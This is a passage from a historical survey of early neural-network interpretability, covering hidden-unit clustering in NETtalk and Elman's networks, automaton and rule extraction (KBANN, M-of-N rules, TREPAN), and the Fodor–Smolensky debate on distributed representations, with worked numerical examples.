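Examining single units explained only part of how the network worked. About a fifth of the hidden units were highly active for any given letter. One responded only to vowels, but most helped represent several regularities and had no simple description. Later researchers found the same difficulty in much larger networks, and some explained it by superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has units.

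Sejnowski and Rosenberg therefore compared patterns across the whole hidden layer. The training words contained 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as "c" with the sound in "cat". For each pairing, they calculated the average activity of each of the 80 hidden units, which gave 79 points in an 80-dimensional space. They then applied hierarchical clustering, which starts with each point in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. The record of the mergers forms a tree. The top division of this tree separated the vowels completely from the consonants. The vowels then divided mostly by letter, while the consonants grouped more by similarity of sound.

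Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks that had started from different random weights. The final weights were completely different, and they could not find single units with the same function in different networks, but the trees had the same main branches. They concluded that anyone looking for what such networks have in common should study groups of units, and suggested that the same might be true of neurons in the brain.

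Agreement between three networks makes it unlikely that the tree was an accident of one training run. But all three used the same human-designed output code, which described each sound by features such as the height of a vowel or whether a consonant stops the breath. Training on those features would probably push any network to treat vowels and consonants differently, so the division at the top of the tree is less of a discovery than the generations in Hinton's network.

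### Words in order

In *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), Jeffrey Elman removed this kind of help by giving a network nothing but words in order. He used a recurrent network, which has a loop that carries information from one step to the next. After each word, the network copied the activity of its hidden units into context units, which fed back into the hidden units along with the next word. Its only task was to predict that next word. The psychologist Jay McClelland compared this to learning a language by listening to the radio. The network trained on a stream of 10,000 random sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", using a vocabulary of 29 words. As in the family-tree network, each word had its own input unit.

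Several words could usually come next, so the network could at best estimate how likely each was, and its estimates came close to the true frequencies. Elman then froze the weights, ran the text through again, and averaged the 150 hidden units' activity over every occurrence of each word. Clustering these averages produced a tree with two main branches, one for nouns and one for verbs. The verbs divided according to whether they took an object. The nouns divided into living and nonliving things, the living things into people and animals, and the animals into large and small.

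Tony Plate warned Elman that the averaging might have produced this tree. The state of the hidden units depends heavily on the preceding words, and in this text, words of the same class follow the same kinds of words. Averaging over those contexts could therefore give similar results for similar words even in a network that had learned nothing. Elman responded by clustering more than 27,000 individual states without averaging them. The overall tree stayed the same, and no occurrence of a word ended up on another word's branch.

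That check deals with the averaging, but even an untrained network might group occurrences of the same word, because they share an input. Elman could have measured how much of the tree came from training by running the same analysis on a network with random weights.

In another experiment, Elman replaced "man" throughout a new set of sentences with "zog", a word the network had never received, without training the network further. In the new tree, "zog" stood in the same relation to the other words as "man" had before. Elman compared this to the way people guess the meaning of an unfamiliar word. But the network had learned nothing about "zog" itself, so the word's place in the tree must have come from the words before it. Elman accepted this and argued that the hidden patterns always represented words in context rather than words alone.

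### Following a sentence through the network

A tree shows which states are similar but not the order in which they occur. For longer sentences, Elman's *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (1991) used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a cloud of points is most spread out, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining spread, and so on. The network's states have 70 dimensions, one for each hidden unit, but researchers can plot its path through them along one or two of these directions.

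The new sentences contained relative clauses, and the verbs had to agree with their subjects. In "boys who Mary chases feed cats", the verb "feed" must be plural to match "boys", although "Mary chases" comes in between. The network failed to learn when Elman began with the full mixture of sentences, but succeeded when he started with simple ones and added complex ones in stages.

To see how it kept track of the subject, he compared these two sentences:

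- boy who boys chase chases boy
- boys who boys chase chase boy

He plotted the second principal component after each word. The two lines separated at the first noun and stayed apart through the identical words "who boys chase". They came together after the main verb, at about the point when the subject's number no longer mattered for any prediction.

Other components distinguished subjects from objects and one type of verb from another. When plotted on the first and eleventh components, a relative clause followed roughly the same path as a main clause, but shifted to one side. A clause nested inside the relative clause shifted the path again. The pattern became unreliable after about three levels of nesting.

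The agreement result is the more convincing of the two because Elman could say in advance what information the network had to carry and for how long. A researcher with 70 components to choose from has a fair chance of finding one that shows an interesting pattern, and the eleventh accounts for much less of the variation than the first. Elman also did not change the state along the second component to see whether the network would then predict a singular verb instead of a plural one. Without such an experiment, the plots show that information about number was present, but not that the network used that component to choose the verb.

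### Weighing a unit by its effect

A very active hidden unit may have little effect on the answer if its outgoing weight is close to zero. Dennis Sanger's contribution analysis of 1989 takes account of this. As Shultz and Elman, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, explain it, the contribution of a unit to an output is

c = w × a × (2t − 1),

where a is the unit's activity, w is the weight of its connection to the output, and t is the correct output, either 1 or 0. The last term makes the contribution positive when the unit pushes the output towards the correct answer and negative when it pushes the other way.

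In the first staircase lamp network, the correct output is 0 when both switches are up. Each switch has an activity of 1 and a weight of 1, which pushes the output away from 0, so it contributes −1. The hidden unit for "both" has a weight of −2 and contributes +2. When only one switch is up, the correct output is 1, that switch contributes +1, and the hidden unit contributes nothing. These contributions show that the hidden unit offsets the switches' push toward the wrong output when both are up, which its activity alone would not reveal.

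Sanger calculated how much each hidden unit contributed to each output unit for every input to a small version of NETtalk. He then used principal component analysis to find the main patterns in these contributions, either for one output at a time, to see which hidden units jointly produced it, or for one hidden unit at a time, to see what it contributed to. Shultz and Elman extended the method to networks in which some connections bypass the hidden units, as in the lamp example.

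One of their networks classified points by which of two interlocking spirals they belonged to. For every point (x, y) on one spiral, the opposite point (−x, −y) lies on the other. The analysis grouped each point with its opposite, and Shultz and Elman inferred that the networks were using the problem's symmetry. But the formula partly guarantees this result. Moving to the opposite point reverses the signs of both the inputs and the correct answer, so the contribution of a direct connection from an input stays the same, whatever the network has learned. Shultz and Elman noticed that multiplying by the correct answer obscured some information, and suggested leaving it out in some cases. They also pointed out that the network has no access to the correct answer while it is computing its own.

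### Extracting a machine

Even with clusters and components, a person still has to describe what the network does. For recurrent networks, some researchers tried to generate this description automatically as a finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads symbols one at a time. The current state and the symbol being read determine the next state, and some states mean "accept". Others meanwhile extracted if-then rules from networks without loops.

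Researchers had reason to expect such machines inside the networks. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland trained an Elman network on strings of letters generated by a small automaton. When they clustered the hidden states, the main groups matched the automaton's states. Each group also split into subgroups according to the preceding letters, although the network didn't need this information to predict the next letter.

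In 1992 C. Lee Giles and colleagues described a way to turn such groups into a working automaton. They trained recurrent networks to accept or reject strings of 0s and 1s according to small test grammars. One of these grammars accepts every string that doesn't contain three 0s in a row. The extraction then goes as follows:

1. Cut the range of each hidden unit into equal intervals, which divides the space of possible states into boxes.
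2. Start from the network's initial state, feed in a 0 and a 1 separately, and record which box each leads to.
3. Do the same from each newly reached box, and stop when no new boxes appear.
4. Label each box "accept" or "reject" according to the network's output there.
5. Minimise the machine by merging any boxes that no further input could tell apart.

Suppose this search finds five boxes in a network trained on the grammar above.

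| Box | Output | After a 0 | After a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | accept | B | E |
| B | accept | C | E |
| C | accept | D | E |
| D | reject | D | D |
| E | accept | B | E |

A and E have the same output and lead to the same states, so they merge. The four remaining states are easy to describe. In the merged state, the string does not end in 0. In B it ends in a single 0, in C it ends in two, and in D it has had three in a row and is rejected whatever follows. A person can read the whole grammar from this table, which would be very hard to do from the weights.

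On these small grammars, the method often recovered the correct minimal automaton. Some of the extracted automata even classified new strings better than the networks they came from. Small errors in a network's hidden-unit activity can build up over a long string, while an automaton is always in exactly one state. This makes such automata useful for learning the grammar, but they fail to describe the network wherever they are right and the network is wrong.

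The result also depends on how finely one divides the space. In 1996 Omlin and Giles showed that different numbers of intervals could yield different automata from the same network, all consistent with the training strings. They proposed trying coarse divisions first and keeping the first automaton that fitted the strings, because they considered a simpler automaton more likely to match the intended grammar.

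### Does the machine belong to the network or the observer?

John Kolen objected in 1994 that the procedure can produce an automaton even when the network doesn't work like one. This can happen because the procedure treats all the states in a box as the same, although tiny differences between them may grow with every step.

A system whose state is a single number illustrates this. At each step the number doubles, and if the result is 1 or more, the system subtracts 1. Starting from 0.20, it goes to 0.40, 0.80, 0.60 and back to 0.20. Suppose an observer divides the range into two boxes, below and above 0.5. The search starts at 0.20, in the low box. The next state, 0.40, is also in the low box, so the search stops because it has reached no new box. The resulting automaton has a single state and stays low forever, although the real system rises above 0.5 after two steps.

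With four equal boxes, the search finds a cycle of four states. This is correct for a start at exactly 0.20. But a start at 0.21, in the same box, leads to 0.42, 0.84, 0.68 and then 0.36, which is in a different box from the start. Using more boxes would give yet another neat machine, with the neatness again coming from the boxes.

An extracted automaton can be real despite Kolen's objection. In 1996 Mike Casey proved that if a network reliably behaves like a finite automaton, even with a little noise in its states, its states must fall into separate regions that correspond to the automaton's states. A fine enough division will find these regions. The doubling system fails Casey's condition because any noise soon changes its behaviour. One can therefore test an extracted automaton by disturbing the network slightly, running it on much longer strings, and checking that finer divisions still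 give the same machine after merging.

In 2018 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced a method that relies much less on boxes. They adapted Dana Angluin's procedure for learning an automaton from queries. The program tests whether the network accepts particular strings, builds the smallest automaton consistent with the results, and looks for a string that the automaton and the network classify differently. It uses any such string to improve the automaton. Boxes only guide this search, and the program refines them when they are too coarse. The search sometimes found short strings that the network misclassified, even though the network had made no mistakes on its test set.

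This largely answers Kolen's objection, because the automaton has to match the network's behavior, not someone's division of its states. But it gives up some of the original aim, since two networks with quite different internal workings would yield the same automaton if they accepted the same strings. Unless the search for disagreements between the automaton and the network is exhaustive, an untested string may still reveal one.

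### A theory of mind

Several of these researchers were interested in how people think and learn, and few were trying to explain a product to its users. McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton begin *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing* by asking "What makes people smarter than machines?" Sejnowski and Rosenberg reported that NETtalk, like human learners, remembered new words better when practice was spread out. Elman used prediction to investigate how much grammar a learner could get from word order alone.

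The inventors of backpropagation stated in their 1986 paper that the procedure in its current form was not a plausible model of how brains learn, but they thought its success made it worth looking for more plausible methods. Bau's description of them as looking for a plausible computational model of the brain therefore needs some qualification. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) include Hinton, Elman and Giles in the history of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a trained network's internal parts and steps produce its behaviour. They note that this early work predates the term and that concerns about AI safety did not motivate it.

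The psychological aims explain why an argument about distributed representations became so heated. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that networks of this kind could not be a theory of thought. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this property systematicity, and it follows naturally if thoughts, like sentences, are built from parts that can be rearranged. But a network with one unit each for John, Mary and loving would have the same three units on for both thoughts. In a passage that Elman quotes, they wrote that one needs to specify how the active concepts are combined as well as which ones are active. Someone could design a network that combined symbols properly, but Fodor and Pylyshyn thought this would only be an ordinary symbol-processing system built out of units.

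Paul Smolensky replied that a distributed pattern can have parts without having a separate place for each. His method represents each person and each role by a list of numbers, multiplies every number for the person by every number for the role, and adds up the results. Let John be (2, 1) and Mary (1, 2), and let the one who loves be (1, 1) and the one who is loved (1, −1). "John loves Mary" then needs four units:

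| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John as the one who loves | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mary as the one who is loved | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| John loves Mary | 3 | 1 | 3 | −1 |

"Mary loves John" gives 3, −1, 3, 1, so the two thoughts have different patterns. No single unit stands for John, but one can recover his pattern from all four. Half the difference between the first two units is 2 and half the difference between the last two is 1, which gives John's pattern, (2, 1). Half the sum of each pair gives Mary's, (1, 2).

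In 1990, Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that the numbers for "John" in Smolensky's pattern appear only after someone calculates them, so they can't explain anything the system does. The word "John" in a sentence, they argued, is physically present and can therefore have effects. Smolensky's view was that the whole pattern causes the system's behavior, and that describing the pattern in terms of symbols is a useful approximation.

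Elman took a similar position but had a trained network to examine. He compared words to the numbers dialled on a combination lock. Each number changes the lock's state, and the final state depends on the whole sequence, although the lock doesn't store the numbers themselves. His plots partly support this. Clauses inside clauses followed related paths through the network's states, and the network kept track of whether a subject was singular or plural until it reached the verb.

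This evidence still falls short of what Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked for. Elman tested new sentences, but the same grammar had generated them, and he acknowledged that he didn't know whether the network could extend what it had learned to noun phrases with different structures. Shultz and Elman pointed out, in discussing their spirals, that finding an orderly pattern inside a network doesn't show whether its behaviour is systematic. They proposed testing directly whether a network that learns which spiral a point belongs to also learns, at about the same time, where the opposite point belongs.

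## Reading rules from a network's weights, 1988–1996

While Elman and others treated neural networks as models of thought, some researchers wanted them to do the work of expert systems. The slowest and most expensive part of building an expert system was getting rules out of a human expert and correcting them, and in some fields there was no expert to ask. A network needed only examples, but it had no rules to print when a user asked why it had reached a conclusion. Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik, of the University of Wisconsin, compared a trained network to Fermat's note about his last theorem, in which he announced a wonderful discovery without revealing it. They and several others tried to recover what a network had learned by turning its weights into rules.

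### If-then answers from a table of numbers

*Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy* (Gallant, 1987) describes MACIE, a program that could already do this for single cases. Its knowledge base was a small network, stored as a table of whole-number weights that a learning program had produced from examples. Like MYCIN, MACIE could draw conclusions, ask for missing facts and justify its answers. Gallant found it amusing that the justifications were if-then rules, since the knowledge base contained none.

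A small example from the same paper shows how this is possible. It has three findings and three possible conclusions, and the conclusion with the highest total wins. A finding counts as +1 if true, −1 if false and 0 if unknown. So far the user has reported only that finding 2 is true.

| Conclusion | Constant | Finding 1 | Finding 2 | Finding 3 | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
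| B | −2 | 2 | −1 | −5 | −3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 3 | −4 | 4 |

C leads B by 7. The weights of B and C differ by only 1 for each of the two unknown findings, so the missing answers can narrow the gap by at most 2. MACIE therefore rules out B and asks about finding 3. If finding 3 is true, A rises to 6 and C falls to 0. Finding 1 could now reduce A's lead by only 1, so MACIE concludes A without asking about it. The facts that settled the question form the rule "if findings 2 and 3 are true, then A."

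This rule is faithful because the arithmetic guarantees that the network would give the same answer whatever the value of finding 1. But the rule covers only one combination of facts, so a person would need many such rules to learn how the network behaves in general.

Gallant's main demonstration was an imaginary factory that makes lemonade from hydrogen, oxygen and lemons, with eight unreliable gauges and eight possible faults. Someone writing rules by hand would probably link a hydrogen fault to the two hydrogen gauges. The trained network could diagnose a hydrogen fault even when both gauges looked normal, if the other six showed the pattern such a fault produces. It scored about 810 out of 1,000 on noisy test cases, compared with 513 for always answering that everything was working.

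Gallant considered detecting a hydrogen fault 20 times as important as detecting normal operation, so he multiplied the fault's training examples by 20. The weights therefore combined how likely a fault was with how much it mattered, as MYCIN's certainty factors did.

### Every combination that must turn a unit on

Researchers usually described a whole network by turning each unit into rules and then combining the rules. Alexander and Mozer argued that such descriptions could explain a network and help people transfer what it had learned to another task. Subset search was an early way of finding these rules. Saito and Nakano published a version for medical diagnosis in 1988. *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* (Fu, 1991) introduced another, called KT, which Fu tested on detecting wind shear with infrared sensors.

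Suppose a unit stands for "the family is out" and has a threshold of 3. "Light on", "dog outside" and "car gone" each have a weight of 2, and "television on" has a weight of −2. The search looks for combinations of inputs that push the total above 3 whatever the remaining inputs are. No single input is enough. The light and the dog together give 4, but a television that is on would bring this down to 2, so the rule must also require the television to be off. The search ends with four rules for concluding that the family is out:

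- if the light is on, the dog is outside and the car is gone
- if the light is on, the dog is outside and the television is off
- if the light is on, the car is gone and the television is off
- if the dog is outside, the car is gone and the television is off

These rules match the unit exactly if every input is either fully on or fully off, so that each connection contributes its whole weight or nothing. The signs of the weights shorten the search, because no rule needs to require the television to be on. KT also found disconfirming rules, which give the conditions for rejecting a conclusion.

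A unit with n inputs has 2ⁿ subsets of inputs to consider, and even a perfect search can return too many rules. If a unit comes on when any five of ten equally weighted inputs are on, each set of five requires its own rule, for a total of 10! / (5! × 5!) = 252. A unit that comes on when any ten of 20 such inputs are on requires 184,756. None of these rules is redundant, but a person could read dozens of them without noticing the simple pattern they share.

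Researchers therefore restricted the search. Saito and Nakano limited the number of conditions in a rule and, according to *Understanding the data*, considered only conditions that occurred in the training examples. With at most four conditions per rule, they still obtained more than 400 rules for one of their network's 23 outputs. Such a limit can also exclude the rules that describe a unit. In the five-of-ten example, a search that stopped at four conditions would find no rules.

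### Writing rules in before reading them out

Towell and Shavlik noticed that the rules from a subset search often had the form "at least M of these N conditions". The four rules about the family, for instance, amount to "at least three of: light on, dog outside, car gone, television off". Their paper *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* describes a method that searches for rules of this form directly. If a rule requires all N conditions, M equals N, and if any one condition is enough, M is 1.

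Their method started with a network built from hand-written rules. A program called KBANN translated the rules into the network, and backpropagation then corrected it using examples. Towell and Shavlik explain the translation in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (1994). Each condition that must be true gets a weight of 4, and each condition that must be false gets −4. If P conditions must be true, the threshold is 4 × (P − ½). For the rule "if the porch light is on and the dog is outside, then the family is out", the threshold is 6. The unit turns on when both conditions are true, because their weights add up to 8, but stays off when only one is true, because 4 is below the threshold.

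When several rules lead to the same conclusion, each gets its own unit, and another unit with a threshold of 2 turns on if any of them does. Without separate units, meeting half the conditions of one rule and half of another could trigger a conclusion that neither rule supports. KBANN then adds connections with weights near zero so that training can use inputs the rules left out. Before training, the network gives the same answers as the rules, and its hidden units already have names.

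After training, the program turns each unit back into a rule. In the 1991 example, a unit has seven inputs and a threshold of 10.9. Three weights lie between 6.0 and 6.2, and the other four lie between 1.0 and 1.2.

1. Group the connections that have similar weights. Here they form a group of three and a group of four.
2. Replace each weight with the average for its group, which gives 6.1 for the three large weights and 1.1 for the four small ones.
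3. Drop any group that can't affect whether the unit comes on. The small weights add up to at most 4.4. With one large input on, the total is at most 6.1 + 4.4 = 10.5, which is too low. With two large inputs on, it is at least 12.2, which is enough without any help. The small group can go.
4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the thresholds, to make up for any changes caused by the earlier steps. This unit needs no adjustment.
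5. Write down what remains: the unit comes on if 6.1 times the number of large inputs that are on exceeds 10.9.
6. Simplify this to "at least 2 of 3".

If the threshold had been 10, one large input and all four small ones together would have turned the unit on, so the rule would have needed a second part. When a unit needs more than five simplified rules, the program leaves its rule as a sum of weights.

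The program also drops a group if removing it never changes whether the unit comes on for any training example. This is riskier than the arithmetic in step 3, since a group may matter only in cases the examples don't include. But grouping makes the method much faster than subset search. Its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of connections to each unit, rather than exponentially.

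### Finding promoters in DNA

Towell and Shavlik tested the method on promoters, short stretches of DNA before genes where a protein binds to start reading the gene. The data were 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 letters long. The 14 starting rules came from the biological literature. They required particular letters at two binding sites and set a condition on the twist of the DNA, called its conformation. The rules were so strict that none of the 106 sequences satisfied them, so they classified every sequence as a non-promoter and were right exactly half the time.

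*Molecular Biology (Promoter Gene Sequences)* (Harley, Reynolds and Noordewier, 1990) lists the errors that several methods made when they were trained on 105 sequences and tested on the one left out, repeated for each of the 106 sequences.

| Method | Errors out of 106 |
|---|---|
| KBANN | 4 |
| Ordinary backpropagation | 8 |
| O'Neill's procedure from the biological literature | 12 |
| Comparison with the three most similar examples | 13 |
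| ID3, which builds a decision tree | 19 |

A difference of four sequences between the two kinds of network is weak evidence. In their 1994 paper, Towell and Shavlik ran a larger comparison with the examples in 11 different orders, and KBANN again did best. They counted a sequence as an error only if a method got it wrong in most of the 11 runs, which lowered the error count of every method.

Training on fewer examples gives better evidence that the starting rules helped. With about 15 examples, KBANN came within five percentage points of the error rate it reached with 80. Ordinary backpropagation needed more than 50 to approach its own final error rate. The advantage didn't last on a second task, finding splice junctions, which are the boundaries of the stretches of DNA that cells cut out when making proteins. The starting rules for this task were sparse, and with the largest training set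 KBANN did about two percentage points worse than ordinary backpropagation.

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, found that M-of-N rules for promoters were about as accurate on new sequences as the networks they came from. The rules were also more accurate than those from subset search or from programs that revised the original rules directly. On splice junctions, the M-of-N rules were at least as accurate as the networks. The next table gives the rules' fidelity, the share of training examples on which the rules and the network agreed.

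| Task | Method | All examples | Examples the network got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters | M of N | 99% | 10% |
| Promoters | Subset search | 87% | 24% |
| Splice junctions | M of N | 93% | 31% |
| Splice junctions | Subset search | 86% | 38% |

In both tasks, the rules usually failed to reproduce the networks' mistakes, although the last column for promoters must rest on few cases because the networks usually learned their promoter examples perfectly. Towell and Shavlik thought that extraction removed small weights that had adapted to peculiarities of the training examples. Like the automata extracted from recurrent networks, the rules were therefore better for learning about the subject than for finding the network's faults, even with an overall fidelity of 99%.

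The M-of-N rule set was also much smaller. Subset search produced an average of 322 rules for promoters, with 1,582 conditions. The M-of-N method produced nine rules from a network of about 3,000 connections, though five of them contained weights for the reader to add up. Towell and Shavlik called the result "somewhat murky". They judged its readability by counting rules and conditions and by reading the rules themselves, but did not test whether biologists could use them.

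The extracted rules differed from the original rules in two useful ways. They ignored the condition about conformation, and they accepted sequences that matched most of the expected letters, whereas the original rules required all of them. Ortega, in *On the Informativeness of the DNA Promoter Sequences Domain Theory*, made these two changes to the original rules by hand. The revised rules, which allowed two mismatches at each binding site, classified 99 of the 106 sequences correctly without a network or training.

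Ortega found the best number of mismatches by trying several on the same 106 sequences, so this figure somewhat overstates the accuracy. When he chose the number using 85 sequences and tested it on the other 21, the average accuracy was 92.5%, similar to the best learning systems of the time. Most of what training had added to the biologists' rules could therefore be stated in one sentence. Ortega got both ideas partly from KBANN's extracted rules, which is a good result for rule extraction, though it also makes the network seem less necessary.

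Towell and Shavlik also tried invented problems, for which they knew the correct rules. In one, an object belongs to a class if exactly two of six statements about it are true. Expressing this takes 15 ordinary if-then rules of six conditions each, while the M-of-N form needs only "at least two, and not at least three". They damaged the correct rule in 15 ways, built a network from each version and trained it. In seven cases the network couldn't learn even its training examples, because the bad starting rule had left it stuck. In the other cases, whenever the extracted rules classified every object correctly, they were the true rules.

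### Four measures of a good rule

By 1995 there were enough methods for Andrews, Diederich and Tickle to publish a classification, which later reviewers adopted. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, summarise it. Its best-known part sorts methods by how much of the network they use:

- Decompositional methods turn each hidden and output unit into rules and then join these together. The M-of-N method works this way.
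- Pedagogical methods treat the network as a closed box and derive rules from its answers. TREPAN, which learns a decision tree by questioning a network, is an example.
- Eclectic methods examine the units inside but write rules that lead directly from inputs to outputs.

The choice of method depended partly on whether the hidden units had names. Saito and Nakano had no starting rules to supply names, so they worked from the network's inputs and outputs.

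The classification also gave four measures of rule quality. Accuracy is how often the rules are right about new cases, and fidelity is how often they agree with the network. Consistency is whether networks from different training sessions yield rules that make the same predictions. Comprehensibility is how easily people can understand the rules, and researchers usually estimated it by counting the rules and their conditions.

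Rules extracted from a network can't always score well on both accuracy and fidelity to the network. If a network is correct on 90 of 100 cases, rules that copy it perfectly are also correct on 90, and rules that are correct on 95 must disagree with it on at least five. In *Rule Extraction* (2003), Zhou called this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma and proposed ignoring fidelity when the network is a tool for discovering rules about the world, and ignoring accuracy when the aim is to understand the network. Towell and Shavlik had reported both figures and wanted rules that served both purposes.

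The other two measures also have weaknesses. Counting the rules favours M-of-N rules over the longer lists that subset search produces, but Towell and Shavlik admitted that individual rules from subset search were often easier to understand. Consistency compares only predictions, so the two staircase lamp networks would pass, even though rules describing their hidden units would give two different accounts of how the lamp works.

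### Switches, names and hard searches

Most of these methods treated units as either on or off, although backpropagation uses units that can be partly on. For the unit that comes on when two of its three large inputs do, two of those inputs at 0.6 would each count as on, so the rule would predict that the unit comes on. But they contribute only 2 × 0.6 × 6.1, or about 7.3, which is well below the threshold of 10.9. Researchers could train networks with steeper units that were nearly always on or off, but that meant choosing a network to suit the explanation. Small weights could also cause errors, because many that are negligible alone may together change the result.

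To understand an extracted rule, readers also need to know what its conditions mean. In the DNA networks, each input represented a particular letter at a particular position, and each hidden unit started with a name from the biologists' rules. Towell and Shavlik had to assume that training did not change what a unit stood for. When they examined trained networks, the meanings usually seemed stable, but they warned that if the starting rules lacked a necessary concept, training could change an existing unit to represent it. The extracted rule would then have a name that no longer fitted. Their method didn't work on ordinary networks with random starting weights, whose hidden units had no names and whose weights did not fall into such convenient groups.

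In 1996 Mostefa Golea showed that rule extraction also faced a theoretical obstacle, because finding the shortest set of ordinary if-then rules equivalent to a trained network is computationally hard in the worst case. KBANN's translation helps show why, since it can turn any list of logical requirements into a network whose output comes on only when an input meets them all. If the requirements contradict one another, the output never comes on, and the shortest set of rules for turning it on is empty. A program that always found the shortest rules quickly could therefore quickly check any list of requirements for contradictions. This is the satisfiability problem, which no known method solves quickly in every case.

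A worst-case result doesn't rule out success on the networks people use. Training some simple kinds of network is also hard in the worst case, as Towell and Shavlik noted, yet backpropagation often works. Rule length is a separate problem that faster search can't solve, because for some units even the shortest list of ordinary rules is enormous. M-of-N rules shorten the description of a single unit, but expressing several layers in terms of the original inputs makes the description long again.

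Suppose every unit comes on when at least two of its three inputs do, and no two units share an input. One unit needs three ordinary rules. If its inputs are themselves units of this kind, there are three ways to choose two of them and three rules for each of the two, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 rules. A third layer brings the number to 2,187 and a fourth to more than 14 million. Keeping separate rules for each unit avoids this growth, but the reader then has to know what the intermediate units stand for.

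El Mekkaoui and colleagues reviewed 89 papers on extracting rules from networks without loops. This research began in 1988, flourished in the 1990s, declined, and then revived as interest in interpretability returned. They found that most methods suit shallow networks, and only recent work adapts them to deep ones. Most methods also require discrete inputs and outputs, so a person has to divide any continuous quantity into categories before extraction.

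Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe a further difficulty in large modern networks: a single unit may respond to several unrelated things, as many of NETtalk's hidden units did, so a rule for when it comes on may not correspond to any one idea. The newer methods they review first try to separate a network's activity into recognisable features. Some researchers then connect these features to logical rules. They have to work out what each feature represents after the network has learned it, whereas KBANN's hidden units could take their names from rules biologists had already written.

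## Simpler models learned from networks, or used instead of them, 1994–2015

The M-of-N method worked on networks whose weights fell into neat groups, which ordinary training rarely produces. Mark Craven, who worked with Shavlik at Wisconsin, avoided this problem by ignoring the weights. A trained network produces an output for any input, so a program can run it on as many inputs as needed, record the outputs and fit a simpler model to them. Researchers now call the simpler model a surrogate model.

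### Growing a tree from a network's answers

Craven and Shavlik (1996) describe TREPAN in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It builds its surrogate as a decision tree, which sorts each case by a series of tests. Each result determines the next test, and the last result determines the class.

Programs such as C4.5 grow decision trees directly from data, but they soon run short of it. In a set of 303 patients, four tests that each split the cases in half leave about 19 patients on each branch, which is very few for choosing a fifth test. TREPAN can make up more patients and use the network to classify them. It works as follows:

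1. Run the training examples through the network, and replace their correct classes with the network's answers.
2. Pick the branch where another test could do most to improve the tree's agreement with the network.
3. Generate random inputs that would reach this branch, giving each variable values about as often as they occur in the training data. Continue until there are at least 1,000 cases, including the training examples that reach the branch.
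4. Find the single condition that best separates the network's classes. Then try to improve it by building an M-of-N test, adding one condition at a time and either keeping M the same or raising it by one.
5. End a branch when the network gives nearly all the inputs that reach it the same answer. Stop altogether when the tree has 15 tests.

In step 2, TREPAN scores each branch by multiplying the share of inputs that reach it by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. If 40% of inputs reach a branch and the two disagree on 10% of those, the score is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. A branch that only 10% of inputs reach, but where the two disagree on half, scores 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and comes first. Ordinary programs finish one branch before starting the next, which would be wasteful with only 15 tests available.

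Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters in a larger set of DNA sequences than the earlier set of 106, finding the parts of DNA that code for proteins, and classifying members of the US Congress by their votes. All percentages below are for examples the programs had not trained on.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in C4.5 tree | Tests in TREPAN tree |
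|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, though the difference on the promoters task could be due to chance. They were also more accurate than trees from ID2-of-3, a program that learns M-of-N tests directly from data, so the form of the tests can't explain the whole advantage. TREPAN's trees were small, but each test could contain several conditions. Measured by the number of conditions, its heart disease tree was slightly larger than C4.5's (20.8 against 17.5). Craven and Shavlik used these counts to measure readability and did not report asking anyone to read the trees.

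The percentages also show what share of each network's mistakes its tree repeated. With two classes, a tree and a network disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. For heart disease, the network was wrong on 15.5% of patients and the tree on 18.2%, and they disagreed on 5.9%. Both were therefore wrong on the same (15.5 + 18.2 − 5.9) / 2 = 13.9% of patients, or about nine in ten of the network's mistakes. For promoters, the same calculation shows that the tree repeated only four in ten of the network's mistakes, and it matched the correct answers more often than it matched the network. A programmer looking for a network's faults would have learned much more from the heart disease tree.

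### Proving that a rule holds

TREPAN's fidelity figures come from samples of inputs. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1995) introduced validity interval analysis, a method that proves by contradiction that a rule holds for every input in a region.

The unit for "the family is out" can again serve as an example. It has a threshold of 3, weights of 2 from "light on", "dog outside" and "car gone", and a weight of −2 from "television on", but each input can now have any value from 0 to 1. The proposed rule is that the unit comes on whenever the first three inputs are all at least 0.9. If the rule were false, some combination of inputs meeting this condition would give a total of 3 or less. But the first three inputs contribute at least 3 × 0.9 × 2 = 5.4, and the television can subtract at most 2, so the total is at least 3.4. The rule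 therefore holds for all of the infinitely many combinations that meet the condition.

For a network with hidden units, the program keeps a range of possible values for each unit. It assumes that the rule is false and repeatedly narrows the ranges, working forwards from the inputs and backwards from the output. If no values remain possible, it has proved the rule. To find rules worth proving, Thrun started from a single input and enlarged the region around it in small steps as long as the proof succeeded.

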